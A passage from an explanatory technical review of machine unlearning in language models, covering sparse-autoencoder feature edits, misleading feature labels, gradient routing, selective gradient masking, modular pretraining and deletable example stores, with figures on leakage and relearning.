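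| Not covered | Attention layers, and value vectors below the threshold |

A feature's index number matters more than its label. *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), a study of AI agents' tool use, identifies each feature by its model, autoencoder and index, and uses the label only to help the reader.

The "unexplained change" arises because PISCES replaces a value vector with a rebuilt version. If the original vector is Σ m_f d_f + e and the edit changes the selected strengths from m_f to m′_f, the difference between the new vector and the old one is

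Σ (m′_f − m_f)d_f − e

The sum covers the removed features, and a developer can name every term in it. The −e is the autoencoder's error, which rebuilding the vector discards, along with any information in it. Suppose a value vector is (3, 1.2), with a strength of 3 on "Greek", a strength of 1 on "sea", and an error of (0, 0.2). Setting "Greek" to −12 and rebuilding the vector gives (−12, 1), a change of (−15, −0.2). The −0.2 comes from discarding the error and doesn't correspond to any feature. Gur-Arieh and colleagues limit the number of vectors they edit because these small errors add up.

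With the old model, the autoencoder and this record, an inspector could verify that the developer made the stated edit by recomputing every changed vector and comparing it with the released model. But the test results in the record undermine the claim on its first line. The edited model still answered more than a quarter as many questions correctly as the old model, and more than two-thirds as many after retraining.

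### Wrong labels and missing features

An inspector who relies on feature labels can be misled. *SAEExplainer* (2026) examined a feature that Neuronpedia, a public catalogue of features, describes as web development instructions. Texts written to fit that description didn't activate the feature, because it responds to the programming language Dart. Neuronpedia labels another feature as third-person singular verbs, but it actually responds to the word "Hates" in film titles.

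Two of the features that CRISP selected for removing knowledge of dangerous biology are labeled "flowers" and "financial crises". Ashuach and colleagues found that the first is also active on text about viral replication, and the second on text about poisoning and terrorism. A reviewer who excluded these features because of their labels would have left some of the targeted knowledge in the model. Including them, however, could affect what the model knows about flowers.

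Labels can still be useful. Muhamed and colleagues chose 20 features by searching Neuronpedia's descriptions for "Biology", without any forget or retain data. After they tried several thresholds, the result still outperformed RMU. But there is no ground truth for checking a label, and *DECODE* points out that the usual measures of label quality are proxies that can disagree about the same label.

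A concept may also have no feature of its own. For uranium, Gur-Arieh and colleagues found only features for nuclear matters in general, and the edited model kept 36.8% of its original accuracy on uranium. A little-known novelist's birth city is a much narrower target than uranium. In *Understanding Sparse Autoencoder Dictionary Size for Unlearning and Mechanistic Interpretability in LLMs*, Hatua, Cano and Subudhi (2026) suppressed between 50 and 500 features for each of TOFU's fictitious authors. A list of 500 features for one person is traceable in principle, but few people could judge whether the list was right.

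The list also depends on the autoencoder. Hatua and colleagues divided the rise in the model's loss on the forgotten author after suppression by the rise on retained authors. In a 1-billion-parameter Llama model, this ratio rose from 3.1 with about 4,000 autoencoder features to 6.1 with about 64,000. In the smallest GPT-2 model, it fell from 2.3 to 2.0. No layer was consistently best, so a developer can't know beforehand where to intervene. The researchers warn against presenting such interventions as "certified deletion".

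Larger autoencoders don't remove the error term either. Earlier work found that the error levels off above zero as autoencoders grow. *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) shows that a linear function of the hidden state can predict much of this error, so it isn't just random noise. This doesn't prove that facts survive in the error, but a record that lists only features can't rule it out. Clamping features while keeping the error lets any such information through, but discarding the error also changes the hidden state in ways the features don't describe.

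### Choosing the location before training

A developer who decides where a topic will be stored doesn't have to search for it later. Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, control which parts of a network learn from which data. During training, information about the model's error flows backwards through the network to update the weights. Gradient routing multiplies this flow along each connection by a mask α that depends on the text:

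∂̃L/∂v = Σᵤ α₍ᵥ,ᵤ₎ · ∂̃L/∂u · ∂u/∂v

Here L is the loss, v is one unit's output, and the sum covers the units u that v feeds into. With every α equal to 1, this is ordinary training. Setting a connection's α to 0 on virology words blocks the update along that connection, so the weights behind it don't learn from those words. LACUNA used similar masking to plant facts in known weights.

Cloud and colleagues trained a 0.7-billion-parameter model while restricting updates from 20 words, such as "virus" and "genome", to 80 MLP units in each of the first eight layers. Deleting those units raised the loss by 1.69 on WMDP's biology texts, but by 1.94 on ordinary web text. Brief training on web text repaired most of the general damage. After further training on two of the biology texts, the loss was still 0.18 higher on biology and only 0.03 higher on web text. This is evidence that the units had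 specialised, although training on two texts is a mild relearning attack.

The biology loss stayed almost as high when the researchers excluded the 20 words from the measurement, so the units had learned more than those words. Cloud and colleagues call this absorption. Once the chosen units have learned about virology, they also help predict unlabelled virology text, so the other weights have less to learn from it.

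Selective gradient masking, the method in *Beyond Data Filtering*, sets aside one attention head and 64 MLP units in each layer for the topic. It treats text in three ways:

- On text labelled as belonging to the topic, the whole model makes the prediction, but only the reserved weights change.
- On text labelled as unrelated, the reserved weights are zero, so the rest of the model learns to work without them.
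- On all other text, training is normal.

Setting the reserved weights to zero deletes the topic. The resulting weight difference is easy to interpret because it consists of a block that the developer named before training.

Labels are never complete, so some of the topic can leak into the other weights. To measure leakage, the researchers trained a small model on English and Spanish stories and left 144 million tokens of Spanish unlabelled. After deletion, the model was as good at Spanish as an ordinary model trained on 965,000 Spanish tokens, which gives a leakage of 965,000/144,000,000, or about 0.7%. Across different amounts of unlabelled Spanish, up to 40% of the total, leakage in this model was between 0.5% and 2%, and it was higher in smaller models. With data filtering, leakage is 100% by definition, because the model learns from every text that the filter misses.

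In a larger test, the researchers tried to remove knowledge of biology from a 254-million-parameter model trained on Wikipedia. The method needed about 5% more computation to reach the same general performance. Restoring the original performance on biology took 350 steps of retraining, compared with 50 after RMU and 325 to 350 after filtering biology out of the training data. These models are small, and the tests measured how well they predicted text, not whether they could answer dangerous questions.

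*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe et al., 2026) extended the approach to models with up to 5 billion parameters and several removable modules, including ones for virology and cybersecurity. A developer can switch off any combination of modules, so one training run replaces several runs on filtered data. In the scaling tests, the results were close to those of filtering, and removal was harder to undo by fine-tuning than unlearning applied after training.

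However, a module doesn't contain everything the model learned from the module's data. In the 800-million-parameter model, each batch of specialist text also had a 50% chance of updating the shared weights, so some of the influence of the virology papers remains after the virology module is deleted. By the standard definition this is approximate unlearning, even if the model behaves much like one trained without the papers.

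All these methods require the developer to choose the topics and label some of the data before training. A developer can realistically do this for virology, but not for a novelist who asks for deletion two years later. Roland and colleagues tested up to 20 story categories in a small model, far fewer than the number of people who might request deletion. *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (2026) applies gradient masking to an already trained model made up of many "expert" subnetworks. It trains new, removable experts on hazardous text while the original experts train on general text without the new ones, so that the hazardous knowledge in the original experts decays. The attention layers and other shared weights stay frozen, so any hazardous knowledge they contain remains.

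### Deleting stored examples

A model could also keep its training examples outside the weights and use them when it makes a prediction. *Designing to Forget* (Zheng, Tai and Yeh, 2026) builds such semi-parametric models for image classification and generation. A fusion module combines information from the stored examples, and the developer can delete an example from the store without changing any weights. On the ImageNet image set, the gap between the models' predictions and those of a retrained model was 11% smaller than with existing unlearning methods, and deletion was more than ten times as fast.

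An inspector can check directly whether a sample is still in the store, which is impossible with ordinary weights. But the developer trained the fusion module while the sample was there, so the module's weights may still reflect the sample. The remaining gap between the unlearned model and the retrained model is consistent with this. To meet the definition of exact unlearning, the developer would have to retrain the fusion module too, or prove that the deleted sample had no effect on the module.
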